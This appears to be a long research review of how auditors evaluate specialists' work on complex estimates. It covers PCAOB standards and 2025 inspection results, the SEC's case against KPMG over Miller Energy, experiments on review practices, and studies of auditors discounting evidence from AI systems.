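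The new rules also say that if a report from a specialist working for the audit firm contains limitations that affect how the auditor can use it, the auditor ordinarily has to do more work or ask the specialist to do it. The same applies if the findings conflict with other evidence in the file. This is sensible, but it gives a busy team another reason to want caveats removed. If the team persuades the specialist to drop a caveat before the memo is final, it won't trigger any extra work, and an inspector who sees only the final memo can't tell that the caveat ever existed.

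AS 2501, the standard on estimates, replaced three older standards on estimates in general, fair values and derivatives. It requires the auditor to evaluate significant assumptions "both individually and in combination". Evaluating them in combination addresses the difficulty in the Black Bear experiment, but the standard does not prescribe a method. An auditor could recalculate the value with four assumptions changed at once, or write a paragraph stating that the assumptions are consistent with each other. Only the recalculation would have exposed the problem, because Black Bear's assumptions did not contradict each other.

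The international rules are similar in substance but organized differently. ISA 620 covers experts on the auditor's side, both employees and outsiders, while the client's expert comes under ISA 500, the general standard on evidence. Both systems require auditors to evaluate the important assumptions and methods. The revised ISA 540, on estimates, first applied to calendar-year accounts for 2020, as the US rules did. It goes further than the US rules in requiring the auditor, where practicable, to develop a separate figure or range if managers have not dealt properly with the uncertainty in an estimate and don't correct this when asked. The US standard, AS 2501, leaves the auditor freer to keep testing the client's estimate, which risks anchoring the auditor to it.

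### Effects of the revision

Two years after the new US rules took effect, PCAOB staff published an interim analysis of what had changed. They surveyed 17 audit firms and interviewed 31 partners, 12 chairs of boards' audit committees and nine executives who prepare accounts. They chose firms and audits with complex estimates and many specialists because the rules should have had the most effect there.

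The effect was small even there. About a third of the firms said the rules had improved their audits, while others reported limited effects, usually because their own policies already required much the same. Most partners estimated that the extra work took less than 1% of an audit's hours, and none had raised fees because of the rules. Most of the executives and committee chairs noticed no difference in how auditors tested estimates, although a few saw auditors question the company's specialists in more depth.

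Partners who did notice an effect mentioned better communication with specialists, fuller records of their work, and more attention to the separate parts of an estimate (its method, model, data and assumptions). Closer attention to the parts may catch some errors, but it doesn't address the piece-by-piece checking that Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous criticised. The fuller records may mean that teams thought harder, or that they wrote down more of the same thinking because an inspector would read it.

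The staff's statistical analysis depends less on what auditors say about themselves. The chance that an auditor used the work of a client's specialist rose by 10.5 percentage points, more than twice the rise for in-house specialists. Smaller firms accounted for both increases. Some of these firms may have started to examine reports they had previously accepted without much thought. Others may just have started to record what they already did, since the new rules set out separate requirements for the client's specialist.

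In audits that used in-house specialists, the specialists spent no more hours than before, but the share of their hours in the first phase of the audit rose by 2.3 percentage points. Specialists had complained to Griffith and Hammersley about auditors who called them in just before the deadline, so even a small shift toward earlier work is useful. The rules may not have caused the shift, though, because auditors were also moving other work to earlier phases.

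To prepare for the new rules, the Big Four firms spent an average of 48,700 staff hours each on training, or about 60 hours per listed client, although one firm with unusually high figures raised the average. The eight smaller firms in the survey that the PCAOB inspects every three years averaged about 13 hours per client. Four firms outside the Big Four also said specialists were hard to find, which they mostly blamed on the pandemic and a wave of company mergers.

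Firms outside the global networks had long shown more deficiencies in auditing estimates than firms inside them, and the gap widened in the 2021 inspections. The PCAOB warns against comparing years because it inspects different audits each time. But requiring auditors to evaluate a discount rate doesn't give them the skill to do it, and small firms have fewer valuers to ask.

The rules on specialists and estimates took effect on the same day, for every firm at once and in the middle of the pandemic, so nobody can isolate what either set achieved. Griffith and Hammersley's prediction that practice would change little has held up reasonably well so far. But the analysis covers only the first years, and it measured how much auditors used specialists and what they thought of the new rules, not whether they had become better at finding a wrong assumption.

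### The inspection results of August 2026

On 13 August 2026, the PCAOB published reports on its 2025 inspections of the six largest US firms. The figures below, from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026), are the share of each firm's inspected audits that had a serious deficiency. A deficiency is serious if inspectors believe the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

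| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Deficient audits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 6 of 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 8 of 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 9 of 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 10 of 29 |

Since inspectors mostly pick risky audits, the rates for all the firms' audits are probably lower.

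Estimates are still a weak point. The most common deficiencies at BDO, Grant Thornton and PwC included faults in testing an estimate. The PCAOB (2026) report on BDO also lists goodwill and intangible assets among the main problem areas, with deficiencies in two audits. Auditors need a valuer most often for these assets.

"Testing an estimate" is a broad label, though. Failing to test one was also among the faults in Deloitte's three deficient audits, but those faults all concerned revenue (PCAOB, 2026). A company may have to estimate how many customers will return goods, for example, and an accountant can check this against past returns without a specialist. The lists of common faults at these four firms don't include a separate category for specialists, so a reader can't tell whether a team that failed to test an estimate misjudged an assumption itself, ignored a valuer who had doubts, or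 accepted the word of a valuer who had none.

The BDO report also mentions a company that corrected its accounts in connection with an inspection. BDO then reissued its audit report and changed its opinion on the company's controls to adverse. Inspections can therefore help uncover real errors. But in most deficient audits, nobody outside the firm learns whether the number was right. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) also stresses that the findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

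Across the Big Four, the rate of serious deficiencies fell from 20% to 8% in a single year. EY credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who was a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the regulator has become more lenient. He calculates that the trend of recent years would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, and that chance alone would produce such a large drop about once in 14,000 tries. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the regulator's board members and cut the regulator's budget.

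Kramer also points to the dates of the reports. The Big Four's reports had all carried the same date a year earlier, but this time the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, with EY's last. He thinks the most likely explanation is that firms persuaded the board to remove some of the inspectors' findings. The law keeps draft reports secret, and he concedes that his account is speculative. The calculation about chance doesn't help decide between the explanations either, since better audits, softer inspectors and choosing easier audits to inspect would each produce a drop too large to be chance.

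The other two firms show no simple pattern. BDO's rate fell by 26 percentage points in each of the last two years, so its improvement did not speed up when the PCAOB's leadership changed. Grant Thornton's improvement did speed up, from 6 points to 15, but this may be chance because the PCAOB inspected fewer than 30 of its audits each year. Outside the United States the trend looks less favourable. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that the three-year average rate of findings rose from 30% to 33% in a survey of regulators in 52 jurisdictions who inspect firms in the same six networks. The survey covers different firms and different inspectors, so it is only a reason for caution about the American improvement.

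An inspector also supervises expert work, and judges it from a file that other people assembled. Audit teams told Griffith that they removed conflicting passages from specialists' memos because inspectors might ask about them. If firms have since become better at this, deficiency rates will fall even if the estimates haven't improved. The published rates can't show how much of the fall, if any, happened this way.

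### Miller Energy's reserve report

Enforcement cases show in much more detail what went wrong, because investigators can demand documents and testimony. In August 2017 the SEC announced that KPMG would pay more than $6.2 million to settle charges over its audit of Miller Energy Resources, an oil and gas company (SEC, 2017). KPMG had given a clean opinion on accounts that, in the SEC's view, grossly overstated the value of the company's main assets. The partner in charge, John Riordan, also settled.

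Miller Energy had bought oil and gas properties in Alaska in December 2009. The SEC put the price at less than $5 million. Accounting rules required Miller to record what it had bought at fair value, and it reported $480 million. A buyer that gets assets for less than they are worth records the difference, after allowing for any debts and taxes that come with them, as a "bargain purchase" gain. Miller recorded a gain of $277 million, according to the SEC's order against the company.

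Much of the $480 million came from a report by an outside firm of petroleum engineers, the client's specialist. The engineers had estimated the oil and gas reserves under the rules for supplementary disclosures, which companies publish alongside their accounts. To make companies comparable, these rules require every company to use a 10% discount rate and an average of the past year's prices, regardless of how risky its fields are or what oil is expected to cost in future. Miller's chief financial officer took the resulting figure as fair value, although under accounting rules it isn't.

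The difference can be large. At the prescribed 10% discount rate, a hypothetical oil field that will bring in $50 million a year for 15 years is worth about $380 million today. A buyer worried about drilling costs and a remote location might insist on 20% and pay no more than about $234 million. Even a perfect estimate of the oil would not make the engineers' figure a market price.

KPMG became the company's auditor in 2011, after the $480 million had already appeared in the audited accounts for the year to April 2010. The company, a firm of engineers and an earlier auditor all seemed to support that figure, but their support was weaker than it looked because the engineers had never said what the properties would sell for.

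An auditor could have spotted the warning signs without knowing any geology. The recorded value was roughly a hundred times the purchase price, and sellers seldom accept hundreds of millions of dollars less than their assets are worth. Accounting rules treat a bargain purchase as unusual and require the buyer to recheck its figures before recording a gain. The SEC found that KPMG and Riordan knew of facts that should have raised serious doubts about the valuation and did not deal with them adequately. They also failed to notice that the company had counted some equipment twice, once within the value of the reserves and once separately. According to the SEC, KPMG had not properly assessed the risks of taking on this client and had not assigned suitable people to the audit.

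An accountant at KPMG could have asked the engineers what their figure was for, asked the company why the seller had accepted so little, and checked whether the reserve value already included the equipment. None of this required estimating how much oil was in the ground. The auditors in Griffith's interviews were most comfortable with such checks, which compare a specialist's work with other facts about the client. KPMG's auditors therefore failed because they left out checks they had the skills to do, and more training in petroleum engineering would not have been the obvious remedy.

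It also differs from ordinary over-reliance, because the engineers may have correctly answered the question they were asked, but the client used their answer for a different question. A reviewer who checked only the engineers' qualifications, methods and quality of work could have approved all of them and still missed the overstatement.

KPMG settled the case, so no court tested the SEC's version of events. Investigators also knew the value was wrong before they looked for the signs, which makes those signs seem more obvious than they were at the time. Regulators tend to bring cases over large, provable errors, which an accountant's ordinary checks would often have been enough to catch. They rarely bring one because a valuer chose 9% when 10% would have been better. These cases also don't show how often ordinary checks stop a bad estimate before the accounts come out, because the SEC has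 nothing to investigate when a client corrects its figure during the audit.

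## Review practices put to the test

The ordinary checks that KPMG's auditors skipped at Miller Energy are less useful for catching a discount rate that is slightly too low, so researchers have looked for practices that help the same reviewers make better judgments. These practices change how one person thinks about an estimate, change the order of the work, or add another person. Of the two ideas already discussed, the specialist's caveat that Griffith (2014) tested helped mainly auditors who were already worried, and Gold and colleagues did not test their proposal to assess status and competence separately.

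Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments in which auditors judge invented cases. These experiments can show that a review practice changed how people judged those cases. To show that the practice improves real audits, a firm would have to use it on a random selection of its audits, then compare the errors caught and false alarms raised in those audits with those in the rest. None of the studies below did that, though a few use data from real audits.

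### A deliberative mindset

Psychologists distinguish a deliberative mindset, in which a person is still weighing whether to do something, from an implemental one, in which they have decided and are working out how. An auditor with a list of steps to finish before a deadline is probably in an implemental mindset, and the steps lead towards signing off the client's number. Emory Business' *Exploring the Scholarly Inquiry of Kathryn Kadous* (2015) similarly describes a profession that has yet to deal with the unconscious biases that auditors' workflow produces.

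Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015), in *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, found that putting auditors into a deliberative mindset made them better at identifying an unreasonable estimate. These auditors noticed more of the contradictory evidence from different parts of the audit and used it in their analysis. Further analyses suggested that they were thinking differently rather than working harder, which is encouraging for firms with little time to spare.

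A reviewer can adopt this mindset without knowing any valuation, but must be able to recognise a contradiction. Most accountants would see that a retailer's plan to open new stores conflicts with a plan to cut its sales staff. But a discount rate that is one point too low may contradict nothing in the file, in which case a broader search won't reveal the error. Getting better at spotting unreasonable estimates also doesn't show how the same auditors would treat reasonable ones.

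Other experiments got similar results with different prompts. Backof, Carpenter and Thayer (2018), in *Auditing Complex Estimates*, found that prompting auditors to consider how managers had arrived at an assumption made them less accepting of aggressive ones. *Nudging auditors' unconscious to improve performance on an accounting estimate task* tested sceptical wording in a decision aid, a tool that guides auditors through a judgment, and found that it improved both their reasoning and their judgments of the estimate. These are not replications, since each team used its own prompt, but they make it more believable that a small prompt can shift a judgment. It is unclear whether a prompt still works after an auditor has seen it dozens of times in a year.

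A deliberative mindset may also make auditors less likely to act on the problems they find. The Black Bear experiment did not establish why auditors who saw bias in an estimate so often failed to ask for a change. The doctoral thesis *An investigation of the relationship between mindsets and tasks* separates sceptical judgment (noticing a problem) from sceptical action (doing something about it). In its experiment, a deliberative mindset helped with judgment, while an implemental mindset helped with action. If that result holds, an auditor who keeps weighing the evidence may find the bias but never confront the client. Firms might do better to have auditors weigh the estimate first and then, as a separate step, plan how to raise any problem.

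The international ethics code for accountants has addressed mindset since the end of 2021, and *A Study of Auditors Professional Skepticism* suggests that findings like these may have contributed to that change. But the experiments tested prompts tied to a particular task, and a general duty in a code is a much weaker reminder.

### Recording evidence on both sides

Austin, Hammersley and Ricci (2019) write in *Improving Auditors' Consideration of Evidence Contradicting Management's Estimate Assumptions* that auditors tend to start out wanting to support the client's accounting. This preference influences their first conclusions, which then influence how they read the evidence, so they dismiss whatever doesn't fit. The official text on the new US estimates standard, published by the SEC, also includes the concern that auditors may give too much weight to evidence that confirms the client's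 figure.

Austin and colleagues tested a remedy that changes only what auditors write down. Some auditors documented the evidence for and against the client's assumptions, and others documented only the evidence in favour. Those who recorded both sides dismissed less of the contrary evidence and evaluated a biased estimate better.

How much auditors would benefit in practice depends on what they do now. The experiment compared two-sided notes with one-sided notes, which may themselves do some harm, because people who have just written out a case tend to believe it. A firm whose forms cover only supporting points would gain the most, while an auditor who already records both sides would gain little.

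There is a bigger obstacle outside the laboratory. Two-sided notes put into the file exactly the sort of material that Griffith's interviewees took out of specialists' memos, for fear that an inspector would ask why the partner had signed. Unless inspectors treat a recorded doubt as a sign of good work, teams have a reason to keep the second column short. (AI researchers have tested a relative of this practice, in which a judge sees arguments for both answers.)

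The practice asks for little expertise as long as somebody has already gathered the contrary evidence. It can't supply evidence that nobody looked for.

### Taking the specialist's perspective

Auditors can struggle to evaluate a specialist's memo simply because it is hard to read. Joe, Wu and Zimmerman (2018), in *Overcoming Communication Challenges*, gave auditors the same technical content in either an easier or a harder presentation. Auditors who got the harder version evaluated the evidence less critically and used it less.

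The researchers then asked some auditors to adopt the specialist's perspective before reading the hard version. These auditors were more critical than those who kept an auditor's perspective. Among auditors who chose to follow up on the specialist's evidence, those who had taken the specialist's perspective asked more questions and planned more work to test it.

That comparison includes only people who chose to follow up, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. More questions are also not necessarily better ones. The researchers reasonably treat follow-up as part of good auditing, but someone can ask more questions and still miss an error.

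The practice still has some appeal for reviewers who know less than the specialist. In interviews, auditors were vague about how they reviewed a valuer's memo, and imagining having to defend the valuer's choices at least gives them a way to begin. But the same experiment suggests an easier remedy. If auditors are more critical when the presentation is simpler, firms could ask specialists to write more simply.

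### When to make an independent estimate

In the gross profit experiment, 54% of auditors who made their own estimate before seeing the client's figure found the planted error, compared with 13% of the others. *Can Auditor-Developed Independent Estimates Reduce Management's Biasing Influence?* (Fitzgerald, Wolfe and colleagues, 2020) found nearly the opposite effect of timing when managers tried to persuade auditors. Auditors who built an independent estimate after the persuasion attempt were less susceptible to it, while those who built one beforehand remained susceptible.

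Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute this to recency, the tendency to give most weight to whatever came last, whether that was the auditor's own calculation or what the client said. In a further experiment without any independent estimate, auditors gave most weight to what they heard first. That is a problem for auditors who make no estimate, because they usually hear from the client first.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Pike and colleagues varied whether auditors could see a number while they were estimating, and Fitzgerald and colleagues varied when managers made their case. In the gross profit experiment, everyone finished by reading the same five explanations and test results, so neither group had a recency advantage. A bare figure may distort the auditor's estimate, while an argument may distort how the auditor later uses it. That would account for both results, though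 neither experiment was designed to separate the two effects.

It also complicates the advice to record an estimate first and then ask the client to explain the gap. In the earlier example, the client valued an asset at $111.1 million and the auditor valued it at $95.2 million. If the auditor meets the finance director right before deciding, the $95.2 million estimate may have lost some of its influence by then. It would be safer to estimate without the client's figure, hear the client's explanation, and then rework the estimate with any new facts before deciding, though nobody in either study followed that order.

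Both experiments involve estimates that auditors can make themselves. For goodwill, the auditor needs a valuer to produce the independent estimate, and a valuer who knows what answer the team hopes for may stretch the inputs to reach it, as some specialists admitted in interviews.

### Looking back at the client's record

US standards require auditors to compare last year's significant estimates with what happened, because a client that was too optimistic before may be so again. Auditors can do this look-back without valuation skill, as long as they have an outcome to compare with, such as a later market price.

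Bhattacharjee, Moreno and Wright, in *The Impact of Prior Estimate Accuracy and Evidence Strength on Auditors' Scrutiny*, tested how a track record affects auditors' other judgments. They had 63 audit seniors assess a client's investment that had no market price. The client proposed a discount rate of 11%, citing three supposedly comparable companies. The company most like the investment used 14.5%, a less similar one used 10.5%, and a poor match used 9%.

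Half the seniors learned that the client's values for other investments had proved accurate once market prices became available. The rest learned that the client had been forced to reduce its values.

| | Accurate record | Inaccurate record |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny the client's inputs need (1–9, 5 is typical) | 5.33 | 6.57 |
| Reasonableness of the poor match (1–7) | 3.45 | 2.30 |
| Discount rate chosen | 12.4% | 14.0% |
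| Gain implied by that rate | $6.7 million | $3.7 million |

The researchers consider the difference in scrutiny appropriate, since a client with a bad record needs more checking. They consider the rest a mistake, because the client's record can't make two companies more alike, and the seniors could see for themselves how little the poor match resembled the investment. When the client's record was accurate, the seniors did not distinguish between a poor match and a very poor one. A second experiment by the same team, in which the record concerned obsolete inventory instead of investments, gave consistent results.

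To establish the right answer, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had asked ten audit partners to judge the case without any history. All ten chose a rate of 14% or more. After they learned the client's record, nine kept their rate. The other, who had read about the inaccurate record, moved from 15% to 16%. This is decent evidence that experts think the record shouldn't matter here. But the partners had already committed to a rate, and people are often reluctant to revise an answer they have just given. The record may also deserve some weight, because a client whose past values held up is more likely to have picked its comparisons fairly.

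No group of seniors judged the case without reading about a past record, so we can't tell whether the good record made auditors less careful or the bad one made them more careful. The seniors who read about a bad record ended up near the partners' answer, and those who read about a good one planned about the usual amount of scrutiny, which may be too little.

Data from real audits suggest a different problem. *Auditing the Fair Values of Investment Securities* (Hogan, Stein and Stuber, 2020) examines 1.3 million securities that US insurers held between 2012 and 2018. Several insurers often own the same security, so the paper treats the value they most commonly reported as the true one. More than a third of the holdings differed from that value by over 5%, though these differences mostly cancelled out across a portfolio. Past errors were a weak warning sign, since an insurer that had greatly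 overvalued its portfolio the year before was about 3% more likely to have differences of this size, both above and below the common value.

Expert auditors, meaning the Big Four and the leading firms in each local market, did not seem to use the warning. Their clients had smaller errors when the warning sign was on the security itself, for instance when the insurer had priced it without outside help. The researchers found no such benefit when the auditor had to connect this year's values with last year's inflation. When an insurer's reserves for claims looked biased, clients of the local leaders even had larger errors in their investments, perhaps because the auditors had moved their effort to the reserves.

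Auditors gave the client's record too much weight in the laboratory and seem to have given it too little in the field, perhaps because the experimenters put the record in front of their participants. A firm that requires a look-back should probably have auditors use it to decide how much work to do, and have them judge the comparison companies before reading it. The partners worked in roughly that order, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test it on seniors.

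### Review by a more senior person

Audit firms routinely guard against one person's mistakes by having someone more senior review the work. Pike and colleagues cite Roebuck and Trotman (1992), who found that 82% of managers' review comments called for more audit work. This suggests that reviewers do more than sign off on the work, but the figure doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

Trotman and Yetton (1985) had auditors judge the quality of a client's internal controls, and found that judgments varied less from one auditor to another after a manager had reviewed them. Pairs of seniors working together reduced the variation about as much, and so did taking the simple average of two seniors' separate answers. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a second opinion, whatever the second person's rank. Lower variation also doesn't mean the judgments were more accurate, since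 auditors can agree on a wrong answer.

Some arithmetic shows why a second opinion helps and when it stops helping. Suppose two auditors each typically miss an asset's value by $12 million, with errors that lean neither way. If their errors are independent, some cancel, and the average of their two figures typically misses by 12 ÷ √2, or about $8.5 million. If the errors have a correlation of r, the formula becomes:

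typical error of the average = 12 × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

If the two auditors' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of their estimates misses by $11.4 million, so adding the second auditor improves accuracy almost not at all. A reviewer who starts by reading the first auditor's reasoning is likely to share some of its errors.

Reviewers do have an advantage. Libby and Trotman (1993) compared the evidence auditors remembered after making a judgment with what others remembered after reviewing that judgment. Those who had made the judgment remembered relatively more of the evidence that fitted it, while reviewers, who had no earlier answer to defend, were more alert to evidence against it.

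A reviewer's rank affects which errors they catch. In an experiment by Ramsay (1994), managers were better than seniors at finding conceptual errors in audit files, such as a test that doesn't support the conclusion, while seniors were better at finding mechanical ones, such as a missing or miscopied figure. A manager would therefore be more likely to notice that an engineer's reserve report answers a different question from the one in the accounts. But neither rank comes with knowledge of valuation, so a third accountant who reads the valuer's memo may understand the discount rate no better than the first two.

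Reviewers can also judge only what the preparer chose to write down. Ricchiute (1999) found that audit seniors documented evidence in a way that favoured their own conclusion, and that partners who relied on this documentation leaned towards the same conclusion. *Auditor Integration of IT Specialist Input on Internal Control Issues* (Estep, 2016) cites the study as evidence that subordinates' recommendations influence their superiors. A specialist's memo that an audit team has edited to fit its own view poses the same risk.

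Reputation also affects how reviewers judge work. Tan and Jamal (2001) asked managers to evaluate memos by outstanding and average seniors. When average managers knew who had written a memo, they favoured the outstanding seniors' work, whereas outstanding managers were not swayed. Hiding the names would prevent this, which is easy in an experiment but hard in an audit team of six people who share a room.

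Expecting a review can even make the original work worse. *Eliciting deliberative and implemental mindsets in audit planning* compared auditors who planned tests for fraud. Some were offered a reward for an effective plan, some had to account for their work, and some were anonymous. Those offered a reward thought more deliberatively, were better at identifying potential fraud, and planned more hours for effective tests. The paper's explanation is that people who expect a review follow the approach that satisfied earlier reviewers, while people rewarded for results have to work out their own. This is consistent with what Griffith's interviewees said about inspectors. However, rewarding auditors for finding problems could also encourage false alarms.

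### A weaker sense of being one team

Audit firms have encouraged auditors and specialists to see themselves as a single team. Estep tested whether this makes auditors better at using advice. She had 101 audit seniors from eight firms rate how serious some weaknesses were in four clients' controls, on a scale from 1 to 11. The top of the scale is a "material weakness", meaning there is a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will go undetected.

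The seniors then read one of two descriptions of an IT specialist from their own firm. In the version meant to create a strong team identity, the specialist enjoyed thinking about audit issues, tried to sit with the team and was a core member of it. In the weak version, the specialist did not particularly enjoy audit issues, sat elsewhere and was on the team only because someone had to be. The seniors then saw the specialist's rating of each problem and could revise their own.

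Estep measured how far they moved towards the specialist:

weight = |final rating − first rating| ÷ |specialist's rating − first rating|

A senior who starts with a rating of 6, sees the specialist's rating of 8.5 and settles on 7 has moved 1 point out of a possible 2.5, which gives a weight of 0.4. The specialist's rating was always 8.5 or 3.5. The accurate rating was 8.5 for two serious problems and 3.5 for two milder ones.

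| Problem | Specialist's rating | Weight with weak team identity | Weight with strong team identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, not IT | 8.5 (accurate) | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Serious, not IT | 3.5 (inaccurate) | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Serious, IT | 8.5 (accurate) | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Serious, IT | 3.5 (inaccurate) | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Milder, not IT | 3.5 (accurate) | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Milder, not IT | 8.5 (inaccurate) | 0.44 | 0.49 |
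| Milder, IT | 3.5 (accurate) | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Milder, IT | 8.5 (inaccurate) | 0.37 | 0.35 |

On the serious problem outside IT, which an auditor should be able to judge, seniors with a weak team identity were better at judging advice. They gave accurate advice three times the weight of inaccurate advice, while seniors with a strong team identity hardly distinguished between the two. On the serious IT problem, seniors with a weak identity gave the specialist more weight overall than those with a strong one (0.41 against 0.27), apparently because they were more aware that they were dealing with an expert in another field. Both differences are significant on one-tailed tests.

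For the milder problems outside IT, the pattern reversed, and seniors with a weak identity gave the inaccurate advice a weight of 0.44 and the accurate advice 0.16. An alarming rating of 8.5 moved them a good deal and a reassuring 3.5 moved them very little, whichever was right. Estep attributes the reversal to auditors' conservatism, and argues that taking a mild problem too seriously wastes time but doesn't let errors through. That is a fair defence for an audit, but the experiment then shows that distance makes auditors resist reassurance, not that it helps them tell good advice from bad.

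Team identity also had no significant effect on how often the seniors reached an acceptable classification, but the accuracy of the advice did. For the serious problems, 95% reached one with accurate advice and 70% with inaccurate advice.

The weak version may have created doubt about the specialist as well as distance. Of the seniors who read it, 15 raised concerns about how effective the specialist or the specialist's work would be, compared with one who read the strong version. That doubt may be what made them careful, much as doubts about the preparer seemed to make auditors attend to the caveat in the Black Bear case. The seniors also could not talk to the specialist, so the experiment could not show the main benefits of a close team, such as cooperation and sharing information. Those benefits could emerge in the interviews that *One Team or Two?* (Bauer, Estep and Malsch, 2019) used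 to study relationships between auditors and IT specialists. Firms would be unwise to separate auditors from specialists on the basis of Estep's experiment alone.

### The practices compared

Most of these practices help reviewers make better use of what they already know. Only an independent estimate adds a new judgment of the value itself, and it requires the most expertise.

| Practice | Kind of evidence | Size of the effect | Does the reviewer need expertise? |
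|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative mindset | Laboratory experiment; other experiments with related prompts agree | Better at identifying an unreasonable estimate | Enough to recognise a contradiction |
| Recording evidence for and against | Laboratory experiment | Less dismissal of contrary evidence and better evaluation of a biased estimate | Little, if someone has gathered the evidence |
| Taking the specialist's perspective | Laboratory experiment | More questions and testing among auditors who chose to follow up | Some, to ask useful questions |
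| Independent estimate | Laboratory experiments that disagree about timing | 54% found the planted error after estimating first, 13% after seeing the client's figures; in another experiment, estimating first gave no protection from persuasion | Yes, the reviewer's own or a valuer's |
| Look-back at past estimates | Two laboratory experiments; field data on 1.3 million securities | Scrutiny 1.2 points higher (of 9) after a bad record, but a discount rate 1.6 percentage points lower after a good one | None for the comparison itself |
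| Review by a more senior person | Laboratory experiments; field evidence on review comments | Less variation between judgments; 82% of comments called for more work | Yes, for conceptual errors |
| Weaker team identity | Laboratory experiment | Weight on accurate and inaccurate advice 0.48 and 0.16 for a serious problem, but 0.16 and 0.44 for a milder one | Yes, to tell good advice from bad |

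## When the specialist is an AI system

Researchers tested all of these practices on judgments about work by people. Audit firms are now also building AI systems to check clients' estimates, and a system's estimate can contradict a client's just as a valuer's can. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested whether auditors act on a contradictory estimate as readily when it comes from an AI system as when it comes from a person. The figures below come from the 2019 working-paper version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*.

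### The same evidence from people and from a machine

The participants were 170 audit seniors from Big Four firms, with four years of experience on average. Only 4% had worked with an AI system on an audit. Their fictional client, Heartland National Bank, had to estimate how much it would lose on loans that borrowers fail to repay. The bank sets this amount aside as an allowance, which reduces its profit. The allowance depends partly on the collateral, the property that the bank can sell if a borrower defaults. More valuable collateral reduces the expected loss.

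Property prices had been rising, so many of the bank's appraisals were out of date. The bank raised the old values by more than the audit firm's method supported, and the difference added $28 million to its profit. Some seniors read that the firm's figures came from its in-house valuation specialists, while the others read that they came from "Amadeus", the firm's AI system. Both groups read that the firm considered the source reasonably accurate and had approved it as audit evidence.

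The researchers also varied how structured the bank's own process looked. In the less structured version, loan officers and credit analysts updated the values using brokers' opinions and their own research. In the more structured version, the bank applied monthly figures from two published price indices to every appraisal. The second process looks more rigorous, but the bank had chosen the two most aggressive of the three indices the audit firm examined. The bank's final values were the same in both versions.

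Each senior then recommended an adjustment. Someone who relied entirely on the firm's evidence would have proposed the full $28 million.

| Bank's process | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Less structured | $22.13 million | $19.94 million |
| More structured | $19.81 million | $11.20 million |

When the bank's process was structured, seniors who received evidence from a human specialist asked for 71% of the difference, compared with 40% for seniors who received it from an AI system. That gap is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the gap in the first row may be due to chance (p = 0.16).

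The two groups had the same evidence, but seniors gave it less weight when a computer had produced it, which is algorithm aversion. Here the aversion favoured the client, because the audit firm's evidence was the main reason to doubt the bank, and seniors who discounted it fell back on the number already in the accounts. If Amadeus had agreed with the bank, discounting its evidence might have made the seniors tougher.

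Seniors thought the bank's evidence was better when the bank's process was structured, whether a person or an AI system contradicted it. But they made clearly smaller adjustments as a result only when the contradiction came from the AI system. Auditors already tend to favor client evidence that is full of numbers, and this result suggests that an AI adviser is less able than a human one to counter that tendency.

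### Aversion or reasonable doubt

The seniors were more worried about the AI system's expertise than the human specialists'. That seems fair, since the specialists had degrees, certificates and years of experience with bank loans, while Amadeus was new to the seniors. When the researchers controlled for these worries and for how objective the source seemed, the combined effect of structure and source remained significant (p = 0.04). The overall difference between human and AI evidence also remained significant but became much weaker. Some of the apparent aversion to AI may therefore be ordinary caution about an unproven tool.

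The seniors also thought it would be harder to persuade a client with AI evidence, although controlling for this belief did not change the results. They may have been right. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which 115 financial executives, mostly chief executives, finance chiefs or controllers, responded to an auditor's valuation of a patent. Their willingness to rely on an auditor's AI depended on whether their own company used AI, according to Goizueta Business School, where one of the researchers works.

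A more serious weakness is that the researchers excluded 29 people who misidentified the source of the firm's evidence or the bank's method. Twelve of them were in the group with the AI system and the structured process, about a quarter of that group. In the group with human specialists and the less structured process, 3 of 50 were excluded. With all 199 people included, the combined effect of source and structure is no longer significant (p = 0.16). Excluding inattentive participants is common, but excluding them so unevenly could make the remaining groups differ in other ways.

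The published abstract describes the second factor as whether inputs are objective or subjective. It mainly emphasizes the general finding that auditors propose smaller adjustments when AI contradicts the client, "particularly" when the client's inputs are relatively objective. The working paper had concluded that aversion appeared only with a structured process.

### Explanations, labels and input

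If auditors distrust AI evidence because they know little about it, a fuller explanation should increase their trust. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) gave 98 audit managers evidence that a client's reserve for insurance claims was $28 million too low. The evidence came from either a human specialist or an AI system, and it included either a brief outline of the work or a detailed account of the method and assumptions.

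Managers given the brief outline proposed smaller adjustments when the evidence came from AI than when it came from a human specialist. The detailed account led managers to rely more on the AI system and less on the human specialist, so they relied on the two about equally. Commerford and Holman argue that people with little information use the source as a shortcut, and that detail lets them judge the evidence itself.

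The detailed account removed the difference between sources, but the results don't show which level of reliance was right. Perhaps the details exposed real weaknesses, and managers had been trusting human specialists too much. Or the details may simply have given managers more to object to. A firm that asks all its specialists for longer memos might therefore make its auditors tougher on a client when AI challenges it and softer when a human valuer does.

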